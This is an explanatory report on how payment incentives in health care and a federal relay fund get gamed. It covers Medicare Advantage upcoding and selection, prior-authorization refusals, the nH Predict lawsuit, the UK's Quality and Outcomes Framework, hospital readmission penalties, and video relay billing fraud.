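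MedPAC illustrates the value of a diagnosis with an 80-year-old man in 2022. The plan received $6,726 a year for his age and sex and $1,284 for uncomplicated diabetes, a total of $8,010. If it also reported vascular disease, its payment rose by $3,620 (45%) to $11,630, whether or not it spent anything on treating the disease. The diagnosis must be recorded again the next year for the extra payment to continue.

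These prices come from traditional Medicare, where doctors earn little by recording every diagnosis and often leave some out. That makes the prices too high for plans with fuller records. Suppose 100 people have vascular disease but their doctors record it for only 50. The pricing model attributes the disease's costs in the other 50 to their age or other illnesses, which inflates the prices for those factors. A plan that records all 100 cases collects the price of vascular disease for each, plus the inflated prices for age and other illnesses.

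Another of MedPAC's examples shows how a higher score affects competition. Three plans cover the same people at a cost of $900 per person per month. Plan B records more diagnoses than the others, and Plan Z has the best quality rating.

| Plan | Quality rating | Risk score | Benchmark after risk adjustment | Rebate for extra benefits |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 3.5 stars | 0.97 | $923 | $15 |
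| B | 3.5 stars | 1.03 | $981 | $52 |
| Z | 5 stars | 0.97 | $970 | $49 |

Plan B can offer members slightly more in extra benefits than Plan Z and more than three times as much as Plan A. People who compare plans by these benefits will tend to choose Plan B, which has the most thorough coders.

### How plans raise their risk scores

Geruso and Layton (2020), which MedPAC cites, measured this effect with data from US counties. In the first year after people joined a private plan, their risk scores rose about 6% faster than scores in traditional Medicare, and in the second year about 2% faster. Changing insurers doesn't make people sicker, so the plans probably record more diagnoses.

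Laboratory results support this. Oseran and colleagues (2025) used them and medical records to check how common several conditions really were. Diabetes was more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare, but obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were not. Yet Kronick and colleagues (2025) found that plans reported obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare did, and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. Either doctors in traditional Medicare leave out many real cases or plans report cases that do not exist, and Medicare pays more in both situations.

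Plans mainly use two methods to find additional diagnoses. In a *chart review*, staff search medical records for conditions that doctors did not report to the plan. In a *health risk assessment*, a member answers questions about their health at an annual checkup or during a home visit. Plans reported 5.7 million conditions for 2022 based only on an assessment, with no sign that a doctor or hospital had treated the condition that year. The two methods brought in about $34 billion in 2023, or 8% of all payments to plans. MedPAC notes that some plans and their vendors appear to use AI to pick the charts most likely to increase revenue.

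A plan can also pass the incentive on to doctors by paying their medical group a percentage of the plan's revenue. Meyers and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who joined corporate primary care practices, which often have such contracts. The risk scores of these doctors' patients rose by 25% within two years, but the patients did not use more care, and scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise.

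Recording a patient's real conditions more completely is legal, but reporting a diagnosis that the medical record does not support breaks Medicare's rules. The Inspector General of the US health department audited diagnoses that seemed especially likely to be wrong, so the results do not give an error rate for all diagnoses. Medical records did not support 70% of the audited diagnoses. For acute strokes, the figure was 96%, generally because the patient had had a stroke in the past, and a past stroke does not raise the payment.

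Allegations of upcoding often end without a ruling. In August 2026, the home health company Monogram Health agreed to pay $2.4 million over allegations that it had inflated diagnosis codes under contracts with the insurers Cigna and Humana (Mukherjee, 2026, *Monogram Health to pay $2.4M to settle Medicare Advantage upcoding allegations*). The same month, two groups of shareholders sued UnitedHealth, another large insurer, alleging that it had shut down an internal audit of its Medicare billing (Hughes, 2026, *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years*).

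Medicare's own audits have recovered little money. Those of 37 contracts for 2007 recovered $13.7 million. A 2023 rule would have let auditors apply the error rate in a sample of a plan's members to its wider membership, but a federal court struck the rule down in September 2025, and Medicare has appealed.

Changes to the formula have worked better. By law, Medicare cuts every plan's risk scores by at least 5.9% to offset the extra coding, but this penalizes plans that add few codes and still leaves those that add many with a gain. Between 2024 and 2026, Medicare also phased in a new risk model, which drops some diagnoses that plans report unusually often. The model pays the same for diabetes with and without complications, so a plan no longer gains by reporting the more severe form. MedPAC estimates that extra coding raised scores by 17% in 2023 and projects 10% for 2026, with the largest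 drop at the companies that coded most aggressively. After the 5.9% cut, scores in 2026 would still be about 4% too high, which would cost Medicare $22 billion.

MedPAC recommends that Congress go further by having Medicare ignore diagnoses from health risk assessments and use two years of records. Using two years would pick up more of the conditions that doctors in traditional Medicare miss. Medicare would then adjust for the remaining difference in coding, possibly with larger cuts for the plans that code most.

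### Members who cost less than their scores predict

Medicare can overpay a private plan even if every diagnosis is correct. Two people with the same illnesses may have very different costs because one goes to the doctor readily and the other avoids going. Suppose Medicare predicts that each will cost $10,000, but in traditional Medicare the first would cost $13,000 and the second $7,000. If only the second joins a private plan, Medicare pays $3,000 more than it would have spent otherwise.

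MedPAC estimates this effect, called *favorable selection*, from people who switch from traditional Medicare to a plan. It compares their spending before the switch with what their risk scores predicted, then estimates how the difference changes over time. It calculates that plan members in 2023 would have cost 9% less than predicted if they had been in traditional Medicare. It projects that favorable selection will add $57 billion to Medicare's costs in 2026, far more than coding. People who join a plan as soon as they become eligible for Medicare have no earlier spending in the program to compare, but two recent studies found even stronger selection among them.

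This does not prove that plans engage in cream-skimming. People who use a lot of care may choose traditional Medicare because most plans limit them to certain doctors and require approval for some treatments. Plans may also design benefits that discourage such people from enrolling. MedPAC says it often cannot separate these causes with the data it has. It has found favorable selection even among people with high risk scores, so a plan can profit from seriously ill members if they cost less than their scores predict.

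### The overall cost and the plans' reply

MedPAC expects Medicare to spend $76 billion (14%) more on private plan members in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare. The difference was 21% in 2023, and the new risk model accounts for much of the decline. The extra spending raises 2026 premiums by about $175 per person, including for people in traditional Medicare.

The plans dispute these estimates. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo from the advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by the heads of the Medicare agency that puts the effect of coding at only 1.5% to 2%. *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* (Becker's, 2026) quotes an industry statement that MedPAC's estimates "do not accurately reflect Medicare Advantage spending" and ignore the program's value.

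The lower estimate of coding would reduce the total but not eliminate it, because selection alone accounts for $57 billion. MedPAC also checks its results against studies of how much less plans spend on medical care than traditional Medicare would for the same people. The studies it reviewed found reductions of 12% to 16%. If coding and selection had no effect, the plans' own bids would imply a reduction of 28%. After MedPAC allows for both, the bids imply a reduction of 18%, which is much closer to the studies' findings.

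The plans have a better argument that Congress shares responsibility. As the USC Schaeffer Center notes in *MedPAC findings versus the insurance industry*, MedPAC's total also reflects rules that Congress wrote, such as quality bonuses and generous benchmarks in counties with low spending. Members benefit from the extra money too. Rebates average $2,660 per member in 2026, and plans, unlike traditional Medicare, must limit what members pay out of pocket each year. But plans do not report enough data to show how much members use the extra benefits.

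### Less waste or less care?

Plans that spend 12% to 18% less on medical care may be eliminating waste, preventing illness or skimping on care, and a fixed payment rewards all three. It lets a plan pay for prevention or for a nurse to coordinate treatment, even if no fee exists for that work, and keep the savings when a member stays out of the hospital.

The evidence on spending is reasonably consistent, though each study has weaknesses. Jung and colleagues (2025) used a sample from every state and found 13% lower spending in private plans, but they could adjust for only some of the differences between the two groups and left out some types of care. Two industry papers controlled better for earlier differences and found reductions of 12% and 10%, but their samples were small and unrepresentative. Their reductions came from medical care, and neither paper found savings on prescription drugs.

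Comparisons of spending cannot distinguish waste from needed care. Medicare would need good measures of quality to do that, and MedPAC says it lacks them. Medicare will pay about $16 billion in quality bonuses in 2026, and 64% of members are in plans that qualify, yet MedPAC says people can learn little from the ratings about the care they can expect. Members are generally satisfied, with scores on nearly all survey measures above 82% from 2018 to 2024. But most members need little care in any year, so high average satisfaction is compatible with poor service for those who need a lot, which Ellis's model predicts under a fixed payment.

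Taxpayers do not receive the savings on care either. Administration and profit make up 13% of the average bid, so the bids are only about 5% below what traditional Medicare would spend, and rebates and overpayments more than offset that difference.

### Refused requests

A plan can cut spending most directly by refusing to pay. Plans often require *prior authorization*, meaning that a doctor must get the plan's approval before treating a patient. In 2023, private plans made nearly 50 million decisions on such requests, about two per member, while traditional Medicare made fewer than 400,000, or roughly one for every hundred people. These figures appear in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter is a critic of the insurance industry, but takes them from the health research organization KFF and other published reports.

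The plans refused 3.2 million requests, or about 6%. Patients and doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. The success rate suggests that many refusals were wrong, but it doesn't apply to all of them, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor sends documents that were missing from the first request.

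Still, at these rates a plan might profit from refusing too much. Suppose it refuses 100 requests for treatments that cost $1,000 each. Patients appeal 12 of the refusals and win about 10, so the plan pays $10,000 and avoids $90,000. It may pay some of that later if a patient asks again or becomes sicker. Meanwhile, patients go without treatment or pay for it themselves, and those who appeal spend time on paperwork while they are ill. If the refused treatment was worth its cost, refusing it is skimping, and making the patient appeal is also burden shifting. Under Medicare's WISeR model, AI vendors that review requests receive a share of such savings.

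An audit of refusals that nobody appealed would measure the problem better than appeal statistics do, because it would include patients who gave up.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

After 1983, more older patients recovered in nursing homes instead of hospitals. Private plans now have a reason to shorten nursing home stays too, and a lawsuit about how one company did so focuses on an algorithm called nH Predict. According to Potter, the algorithm compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need. Its developer, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth.

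Gene Lokken's family and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken, who was 91, had broken a leg and an ankle. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth stopped paying for rehabilitation after about 19 days because of the algorithm. The family then paid for almost a year of care until Lokken died.

The complaint alleges that about 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. News reports often present the 90% figure as nH Predict's error rate. However, appeals by two out of every 1,000 patients are almost no evidence about the other 998 cases, so the figure cannot establish how often the algorithm is wrong.

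Potter also describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm predicted. Employees who missed the target risked discipline. If the documents are accurate, a doctor or care coordinator could formally be in charge of each decision and still have little freedom to disagree with the prediction.

In 2024, a US Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites this finding. The timing suggests that the algorithm may have contributed, but new staff or policies could also have caused the increase, and the increase does not show how many of the refusals were wrong.

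The court has not decided whether nH Predict caused any improper refusal. UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions, and UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026) denies most of the allegations. An earlier ruling dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims concern the company's contract with its members, in which it promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The central question is therefore whether UnitedHealth broke that promise, and the plaintiffs could win without proving that the tool's predictions were inaccurate.

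In March 2026 the judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgment, and how much the company expected to save on post-hospital care by buying naviHealth. UnitedHealth must also disclose how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended how long patients should stay. It does not have to release the source code, data or medical guidelines behind the algorithm, so the plaintiffs may learn more about the company's incentives than about the accuracy of the algorithm's predictions.

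The plaintiffs seek compensation for all affected members, including those who never had a claim refused. They argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave to Amend Pleading* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the clinician review the company had promised. UnitedHealth asked to add the defense that a court cannot second-guess prices a regulator has already reviewed. The judge allowed this at a hearing on September 1, 2026, and gave the plaintiffs more time for their expert evidence, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

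Under Elkins (2026), *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027. Both dates may slip, because the judge asked the two sides in September to propose further extensions.

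## Paying for measured quality in British general practice and American hospitals

Pay-for-performance depends on good measures of quality, which Medicare lacks for its private plans. The UK's National Health Service (NHS) tried pay-for-performance on a large scale in April 2004, when it introduced the *Quality and Outcomes Framework* (QOF) for family doctors. Medicare had begun a smaller experiment with hospitals in 2003.

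Scores under such a program can rise for four reasons. Patients may be getting better care, or doctors may be recording care they were already giving. Doctors may also be spending less time on work the program doesn't pay for, or gaming the measures.

### Points, thresholds and excluded patients

British family practices are typically small and owned by their doctors. The original Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) provided 20% to 25% of a practice's income and had more than 150 measures, according to Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality*. The measures covered practice organization, patients' experience and the care of long-term illnesses such as diabetes.

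Each measure is worth a number of points, which the NHS converts into money after adjusting for the size of the practice and how common the disease is among its patients. Clinical care was worth up to 550 points at first. *How do individuals' health behaviours respond to an increase in the supply of health care?* reports payments of £75 a point in the first year and £125 in the second, so an average practice could earn up to £68,750 for clinical care in the second year.

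A practice earns points according to the share of eligible patients who meet the target. *Socioeconomic inequalities in the quality of care for long-term conditions in England* describes a lower threshold, below which a practice earns nothing, and an upper one, above which it earns nothing extra. The maximum number of points for each measure broadly reflects the work involved rather than the expected gain in health.

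Practices can also exclude patients from a measure, for example when a treatment is unsuitable or the patient refuses it. Without this rule, doctors would lose money by respecting a refusal and would have a reason to avoid patients who were unlikely to meet the targets. But excluding patients is also an easy way to raise a score.

Suppose a measure is worth 10 points at £125 each and has thresholds of 40% and 80%. A practice has 100 patients with high blood pressure and has controlled it in 60 of them. Its score of 60% is halfway between the thresholds, so it earns 5 points, or £625. If it excludes 20 of the patients whose blood pressure is too high, its score becomes 60 out of 80, or 75%, and its payment rises to about £1,094. To earn the same amount through treatment, it would have to control the blood pressure of 15 more patients.

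Doran, Fullwood and colleagues (2008), in *Exclusion of Patients from Pay-for-Performance Targets by English Physicians*, examined about 8,100 practices in the scheme's second year. The typical practice excluded 5.3% of patients, and exclusions accounted for about 1.5% of the scheme's cost. Practices excluded more patients from treatment targets than from routine checks. This fits honest use of the rule, since some patients cannot take a given drug but almost anyone can have their blood pressure measured. Dishonest exclusions also pay best on harder targets, but the low overall rate suggests that such gaming was limited.

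*Testing the Incentive Power of Pay for Performance* (Irshad, Janko and Koshy, 2013) describes an early evaluation in which practices collected nearly 97% of the available points and doctors earned an average of £25,000 more. The new contract for family doctors, which included the QOF, cost £1.76 billion more than the NHS had intended.

### Early gains that faded

Scores that high could mean the targets were easy or care was already good. Campbell, Reeves and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Pay for Performance on the Quality of Primary Care in England*, reviewed patients' records from 42 practices at two dates before the scheme began and two after. In the first year, recorded care for asthma and diabetes improved faster than before, but care for heart disease did not. None of the three improved further over the next two years, which Campbell and colleagues attributed to scores nearing their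 maximum. In surveys, patients also reported slightly less continuity of care. Because the review relied on patients' records, it cannot show whether the first-year gains came from better care or better record-keeping.

The best systematic review is by Ho and colleagues, who found 30 studies, 11 of which had enough data to compare results across measures. They projected each measure's earlier trend forward and calculated how far the actual score was above or below it. They did the same for measures that the NHS later stopped paying for. The table shows the median difference in percentage points.

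| Type of measure | One year after payment began | Three years after payment began | Three years after payment ended |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple checks, such as recording blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | −18.0 |
| Complex checks, such as diabetic eye or foot screening | +24.3 | +10.1 | −46.1 |
| Intermediate outcomes, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 | −12.7 |
| Treatments and immunizations | +3.8 | +3.2 | −2.8 |
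| All measures | +6.1 | +0.7 | −12.8 |

After three years of the scheme, the typical measure was hardly better than its old trend predicted. Complex checks, such as eye or foot screening, gained the most. Practices have to organize these specially, so some of that gain was probably real care that patients would otherwise have missed. Measures that started low also gained more from the scheme.

Defenders can reply that the comparison is too strict. National guidelines and other programs were already improving British care before 2004, and the review assumes that this improvement would have continued at the same rate without the payments. A measure that has reached 90% cannot gain 5 points a year for long. Ho and colleagues accept that this may hide some benefit. But they left out measures whose trend would have passed 100%, and they found a similar pattern among measures with plenty of room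 to improve.

Better recording explains some of the early gains. Under QOF rules, a patient with no recorded blood pressure counts as one whose blood pressure is too high. A doctor who starts writing down normal readings therefore raises the practice's score for blood pressure control, even if nobody's blood pressure changes.

There is also evidence that doctors gamed the metric. Blood pressure readings that counted toward payment were systematically lower than readings from other times of the year, and tended to fall right at the target. Doctors may have rounded a reading down, or measured again until they got one that qualified. Either would raise the score without treating anyone, but it is unclear how much of the total gain came from this.

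### Care that earned no points

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, paying for some tasks draws effort away from others. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) tested this with 19 measures of care that the QOF never paid for. Ho and colleagues report that these measures followed their earlier trend in the first year but were 1.9 percentage points below it after three years. Simple checks fell 4.3 points below trend, while treatments hardly changed.

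Practices seem to have shifted a modest amount of effort away from care the scheme did not pay for. Only one study measured this shift, and doctors could have kept doing some of the checks without recording them. Practice staff told interviewers that they gave less attention to unpaid work and to patients' own concerns, and the decline in continuity is consistent with that. But when the scheme paid practices to give smoking advice to certain patients, other patients received more of it too.

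The measured shift may be small because all 19 measures come from medical records, which contain little evidence of whether a doctor listens well or notices a problem the patient did not mention. *The role of the Quality and Outcomes Framework* (Forbes, Marchand and colleagues, 2017) reviewed studies of people with long-term conditions and found no evidence that the scheme had improved the coordination of care or patients' experience.

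### Deaths and emergency admissions

Deaths are harder to game than blood pressure readings. Ryan, Krinsky and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term evidence for the effect of pay-for-performance*, compared deaths before age 75 in the UK with those in other rich countries from 1994 to 2010. They looked at causes the QOF targeted, including heart disease, stroke and diabetes.

Death rates in the UK were already falling faster than elsewhere before the QOF began, so a simple comparison would have overstated its effect. Ryan and colleagues therefore built a "synthetic UK," a weighted average of 11 countries whose death rates had closely matched the UK's before 2004. Ireland had the largest weight, followed by the United States and Australia.

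After 2004, the UK had 3.7 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people than the synthetic UK. The 95% confidence interval ran from 8.2 fewer to 0.8 more, so the difference was not statistically significant. An earlier projection from clinical trials of the treatments the QOF rewarded had suggested 11 fewer. The simple comparison with all 27 countries gave 12.8 fewer, which shows how much an evaluation can overstate a program's effect by ignoring earlier trends.

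The result is compatible with a useful benefit, but also with no effect. Among roughly 55 million people under 75, 3.7 fewer deaths per 100,000 would mean about 2,000 fewer deaths a year. The NHS spent about £5.86 billion on incentive payments over seven years, or some £840 million a year, so each death prevented would have cost around £400,000. A second way of calculating the uncertainty gave a far wider range, from 23 fewer deaths per 100,000 to 16 more.

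Seven years may be too short for better primary care to affect death rates, though Ryan and colleagues doubt this because drugs and lower risk factors reduce heart disease deaths quickly. Comparisons within England also do not show a benefit. Kontopantelis (2015) studied 32,482 neighborhoods and found no link between local practices' scores and premature deaths.

The strongest sign of real improvement comes from emergency admissions. Ho and colleagues cite a national study of conditions for which good primary care should keep people out of the hospital. By the third year, emergency admissions for the conditions in the QOF had fallen 7.7% relative to the others. Family practices could not easily have produced that result by changing how they kept records, but other programs were also trying to prevent these admissions.

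### When the payments stopped

In 2014 the NHS removed many measures from the scheme. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) used electronic records from 2010 to 2017 to compare 12 measures that lost their payments with 6 that kept them. Recorded quality fell immediately for all 12 and changed little for the other 6.

The size of the drop depended on how the information entered the record. The share of patients with high blood pressure whose record showed lifestyle advice fell by 62 percentage points. Doctors had to enter that advice themselves, and many probably kept giving it without recording it, which would account for most of the drop. Laboratory results enter the record automatically, so the smaller drops in testing more likely mean that patients had fewer tests, which is a real loss of care. Thyroid testing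 for people with an underactive thyroid, for example, fell by 12 points. The University of Dundee's *Removal of GP incentives associated with decline in quality of care* draws the same distinction.

Scotland abolished the whole scheme in 2016. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compares Scotland with England, which kept it. Ho and colleagues include this comparison in their figures for withdrawal. They also compared the effects of starting and ending payment in 14 groups of similar measures for which they had data on both. After three years, the typical gain from starting payment was 1.4 points, and the typical loss from ending it was 3.9.

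It is strange that quality fell more when payments ended than it rose when they began. One explanation is statistical. Scores were stable before payments ended, so any drop is easy to see, but they were already rising in 2004, so a gain from the payments had to exceed that trend. Ho and colleagues also suggest that the payments may have weakened doctors' own motivation to maintain quality. If so, a payer that introduces a bonus may later find it hard to remove without losing quality.

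Randomized trials of blood pressure care in the United States and chlamydia screening in Australia also found that gains did not last once payments ended. But when the NHS dropped some simple checks from the QOF in earlier years, practices largely kept doing them, perhaps because other measures still rewarded the same work.

England still runs the QOF, but with fewer measures than before and a smaller share of practice income tied to them. Morales and colleagues attribute the reductions partly to concern that practices were spending money on documenting quality without improving it. Some newer payments reward practices for taking part in national improvement projects. In Tower Hamlets, east London, officials let practices switch, without losing money, to a scheme that promoted more holistic care. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024) report in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework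 (QOF)* that 29 of the 36 practices switched, and that the change led to a small decline in QOF results.

The QOF was also meant to raise family doctors' pay at a time of low morale and recruitment problems. It did so at first, but practice incomes later fell behind inflation, and the government felt that it was paying for quality that was no longer improving.

### Small bonuses for American hospitals

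Medicare's Premier demonstration offered hospitals much less money. For six years from 2003, hospitals in the top 10% for quality received a bonus of 2% of their Medicare payments, and those in the next 10% received 1%. The 33 measures included the timing of antibiotics and survival after 30 days.

Jha, Joynt and colleagues (2012), whose study Irshad and colleagues summarize, compared 252 hospitals in the demonstration with 3,363 that published their quality scores but received no bonus. They used records for more than 6 million patients with heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia or heart bypass surgery. At the start, about 12% of patients in each group died within 30 days. The rate fell in both groups by about 0.04 percentage points a quarter, or roughly one point over the six years. Hospitals that began with poor results, and so had the most room to improve, did no better with a bonus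 than without one.

Patient survival therefore improved, but the bonus did not speed this up. Early gains in following recommended procedures also mostly disappeared within five years. The hospitals eligible for the bonus had volunteered, and 90% of them were private non-profits, compared with 61% of the others, so the two groups may have differed in ways the study could not adjust for. Many hospitals in both groups may also have already been receiving similar bonuses from private insurers, which would hide some of the effect.

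Defenders mainly argue that 1% or 2% is too little to change how a hospital works. The QOF weakens this argument because it put far more money at stake and still did not clearly reduce deaths. The choice of measures may matter more. Jha told KFF Health News that if some measures are easy and unimportant, "people are going to naturally gravitate toward what's easy" (*Effort To Pay Hospitals Based On Quality Didn't Cut Death Rates*). One measure in Medicare's next program was whether patients received written instructions when they left, although studies had found that these instructions had no effect on readmissions.

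In 2008, the English NHS copied the Premier model in 24 hospitals in the northwest. Over the first 18 months, death rates fell more in those hospitals than elsewhere. *Long-term effect of hospital pay for performance on mortality in England* (Kristensen, Meacock and colleagues, 2014), which used data on 1.8 million admissions, found that the difference had disappeared by 42 months because hospitals in the rest of England had caught up.

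### Penalties for readmissions

About a fifth of Medicare hospital stays used to be followed by another within 30 days. Readmissions can be a sign of poor care, but they brought hospitals extra revenue (Ody and Cutler 2019, *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*). In 2010 Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which cuts payments to hospitals that have more readmissions than Medicare expects for their mix of patients. It first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Penalties began in October 2012, capped at 1% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments for inpatient care, and the cap rose to 3% two years later.

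The total penalty is small, but each extra readmission can be very expensive. Suppose Medicare pays a hospital $10,000 each for 100 heart failure patients and expects 20 readmissions. One extra readmission is 5% more than expected, so the penalty is 5% of the hospital's $1 million in heart failure revenue, or $50,000. For hip and knee replacements, where readmissions are rarer, the penalty for one extra readmission is more than 20 times the price of the original stay, according to MedPAC's *Mandated report* (2018). In 2018, 81% of hospitals were due to be penalized, and the average penalty was $217,000. The program is therefore a good test of whether a strong incentive works where the small Premier bonus did not.

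Readmission rates fell after 2010, but Medicare adjusts them for risk using diagnoses that hospitals supply. If 20% of a hospital's patients return, as Medicare expected, the adjusted rate is 20%. If the hospital then records more diagnoses and Medicare expects 22%, the adjusted rate drops to about 18%, even though just as many patients came back.

Ibrahim and colleagues attributed 63% of the reported reduction to such changes in coding. The University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction* summarizes their study of 6.3 million admissions from 2008 to 2014. The number of secondary diagnoses rose by 39% at hospitals subject to the penalty and by 20% at exempt ones. This resembles the upcoding in private Medicare plans, but the researchers could not tell whether hospitals were exaggerating illnesses or had previously under-recorded them.

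Ody, Msall and colleagues, in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, found a more innocent cause. Until the end of 2010, the electronic claim form had room for only nine or ten diagnoses, and the new form had room for 25. In November 2010, 81% of hospital stays listed nine or ten diagnoses, and in January 2011, 70% listed eleven or more. The sudden jump suggests that the form was the cause, and *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity of Illness* confirms that patients' measured severity rose abruptly at the same time. Patients at the penalized hospitals already had more illnesses, so the old limit had left out more of their diagnoses.

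When Ody and colleagues counted only the first nine diagnoses on each claim, the extra decline in readmissions shrank by 48%. That share of the apparent success came from better recording of diagnoses, which was probably not gaming. The rest was a real decline of about 1.35 percentage points over 30 months, beyond the earlier trend.

The remaining dispute is whether the penalty caused that decline. MedPAC thinks it did, in part. From 2010 to 2016, the unadjusted readmission rate, which coding cannot affect, fell by 3.0 percentage points for heart attacks, 2.2 for heart failure and 1.7 for pneumonia, compared with an average of 0.7 for conditions the program did not cover. Hospital administrators also said the penalty had a great impact on their efforts.

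Ody and colleagues object that the covered conditions started with higher readmission rates. If better care everywhere cuts readmissions by a tenth, a rate of 20% falls by two percentage points and a rate of 10% by only one. In percentage terms, the decline was no larger for covered conditions than for others, or at penalized hospitals than at exempt ones. Either the penalty had no effect, or hospitals responded by improving care for all their patients and the exempt hospitals followed. *Association between Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* provides some evidence against an effect, because hospitals that depended more on Medicare, and so had more to lose, did not reduce readmissions more.

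A hospital could also game the measure by keeping a returning patient in the emergency department or "under observation," since neither counts as a readmission. Gaming of this kind was probably minor. MedPAC found that observation stays grew slightly faster after the program began, but offset only a small share of the decline in readmissions. They also grew at a similar rate among people who had not recently been in the hospital. Emergency visits after a hospital stay rose about equally for conditions the program covered and for other conditions. MedPAC estimated that fewer readmissions across all conditions were saving Medicare about $1.5 billion a year by 2016, and it credited only part of that saving to the penalty.

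### Did the penalty cost lives?

If hospitals lowered their readmission rates by turning away patients who needed to return, more patients could die. Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, examined 8.3 million hospital stays from 2005 to 2015. They compared the change in death rates from one 30-month period to the next.

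For heart failure, the death rate within 30 days of leaving the hospital had already risen by 0.27 percentage points between the two periods before the program. It rose by 0.49 points after Congress created the program and by another 0.52 after penalties began. For pneumonia, the increases were 0.04, 0.26 and 0.44 points. Heart attack deaths did not follow this pattern. Most of the additional deaths were among patients who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were refusing patients who needed care.

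But the same study found no significant increase in deaths within 45 days of *admission*, a measure that includes deaths in the hospital. This matters because deaths after discharge can rise when hospitals save more of their sickest patients, some of whom then die at home.

In Penn LDI's *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increase or Decrease Mortality?*, a researcher whose own study disagrees with that of Wadhera and colleagues explains why the results differ. Wadhera and colleagues measured national trends, which other changes could have affected. For example, healthier people may have moved to private Medicare plans, leaving sicker patients in the data. The rival study compared hospitals at high risk of a penalty with those at low risk, and counted deaths in the hospital. It found that the death rate within a year of a heart attack fell by 1.3 percentage points, with no meaningful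 change for heart failure or pneumonia.

MedPAC also found no harm. Risk-adjusted death rates fell for all three conditions from 2010 to 2016, and hospitals that reduced readmissions more tended to reduce deaths slightly more. The adjusted rates are weak evidence, because fuller coding can lower them just as it lowered readmission rates. The unadjusted death rate for heart failure rose. MedPAC attributes this partly to hospitalized patients being sicker, since doctors were treating more of the mild cases outside the hospital and admissions per person had fallen by 14%.

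Together these studies make a large increase in deaths unlikely, but they cannot exclude a small one for heart failure or pneumonia. Medicare's penalties for readmissions were also large relative to its penalties for deaths. MedPAC has proposed combining Medicare's hospital quality programs into one that balances the two. MedPAC also suggested comparing each hospital with others that treat a similar share of low-income patients, because hospitals with many poor patients tend to have more readmissions. Congress adopted this suggestion, and Medicare has compared hospitals this way since October 2018.

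## Video relay calls made only to be billed

British practices and American hospitals sometimes made their care look better on record than it was, but they were treating real patients. In the late 2000s, several American companies billed a federal fund for video relay calls that people made only so the companies could bill for them.

The companies provided *video relay*, a telephone service for people who use American Sign Language. A deaf caller signs to an interpreter over a video link. The interpreter phones the hearing person, speaks the caller's words and signs the replies. As with captioned calls, the caller pays nothing, and the relay fund pays the company by the minute at a rate the FCC sets.

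The FCC approved video relay service for payment in 2000. By 2014, people were using more than 10 million minutes a month, and one company, Sorenson, provided about 80% of them. These figures come from Ginsburg (2014), the federal appeals court opinion in *Sorenson Communications, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*.

Because the service is free to users, companies cannot compete on price, and the fund overpays whenever the FCC overestimates their costs. Until 2010, the FCC relied entirely on the companies' own forecasts. The FCC's *Structure and Practices of the Video Relay Service Program* (2013) reports that the rate exceeded actual costs by more than $2 a minute every year from 2006 to 2009.

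### Paying people to call

In November 2009, federal prosecutors charged 26 people with defrauding the fund. The Justice Department's *Twenty-six Charged in Nationwide Scheme to Defraud the FCC's Video Relay Service* names seven companies, including Viable Communications in Maryland. According to the indictments, five of the other six ran call centers for Viable.

The fund was paying about $6.50 a minute, or $390 an hour. The companies paid people to place "run calls," which had no purpose except to add minutes to the bill. Investigators' reports, which the FCC summarized in the Federal Register (2011), describe callers who asked the interpreter not to relay anything and calls in which both sides blocked their video. They also describe interpreters who called themselves, or connected two devices and left them running with nobody there.

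Most of the defendants pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial. Viable's owner, John Yeh, and his brother Joseph admitted taking at least $20 million through a scheme that began around fall 2007. At $390 an hour, that amount pays for about 51,000 hours of calls. A judge sentenced John to 108 months in prison and Joseph to 55, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland-Based Viable Communications, Its Owner and a Former Executive Sentenced*.

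One indictment shows how the companies could afford to buy calls. It alleges that a provider gave the owners of Deaf Studio 29, who paid employees to make run calls, $78 to $97.50 an hour, which was 20% to 25% of the $390 the fund paid for those calls. If an interpreter cost $60 an hour (an invented figure), the provider would still have at least $232 left from each hour of fake calls.

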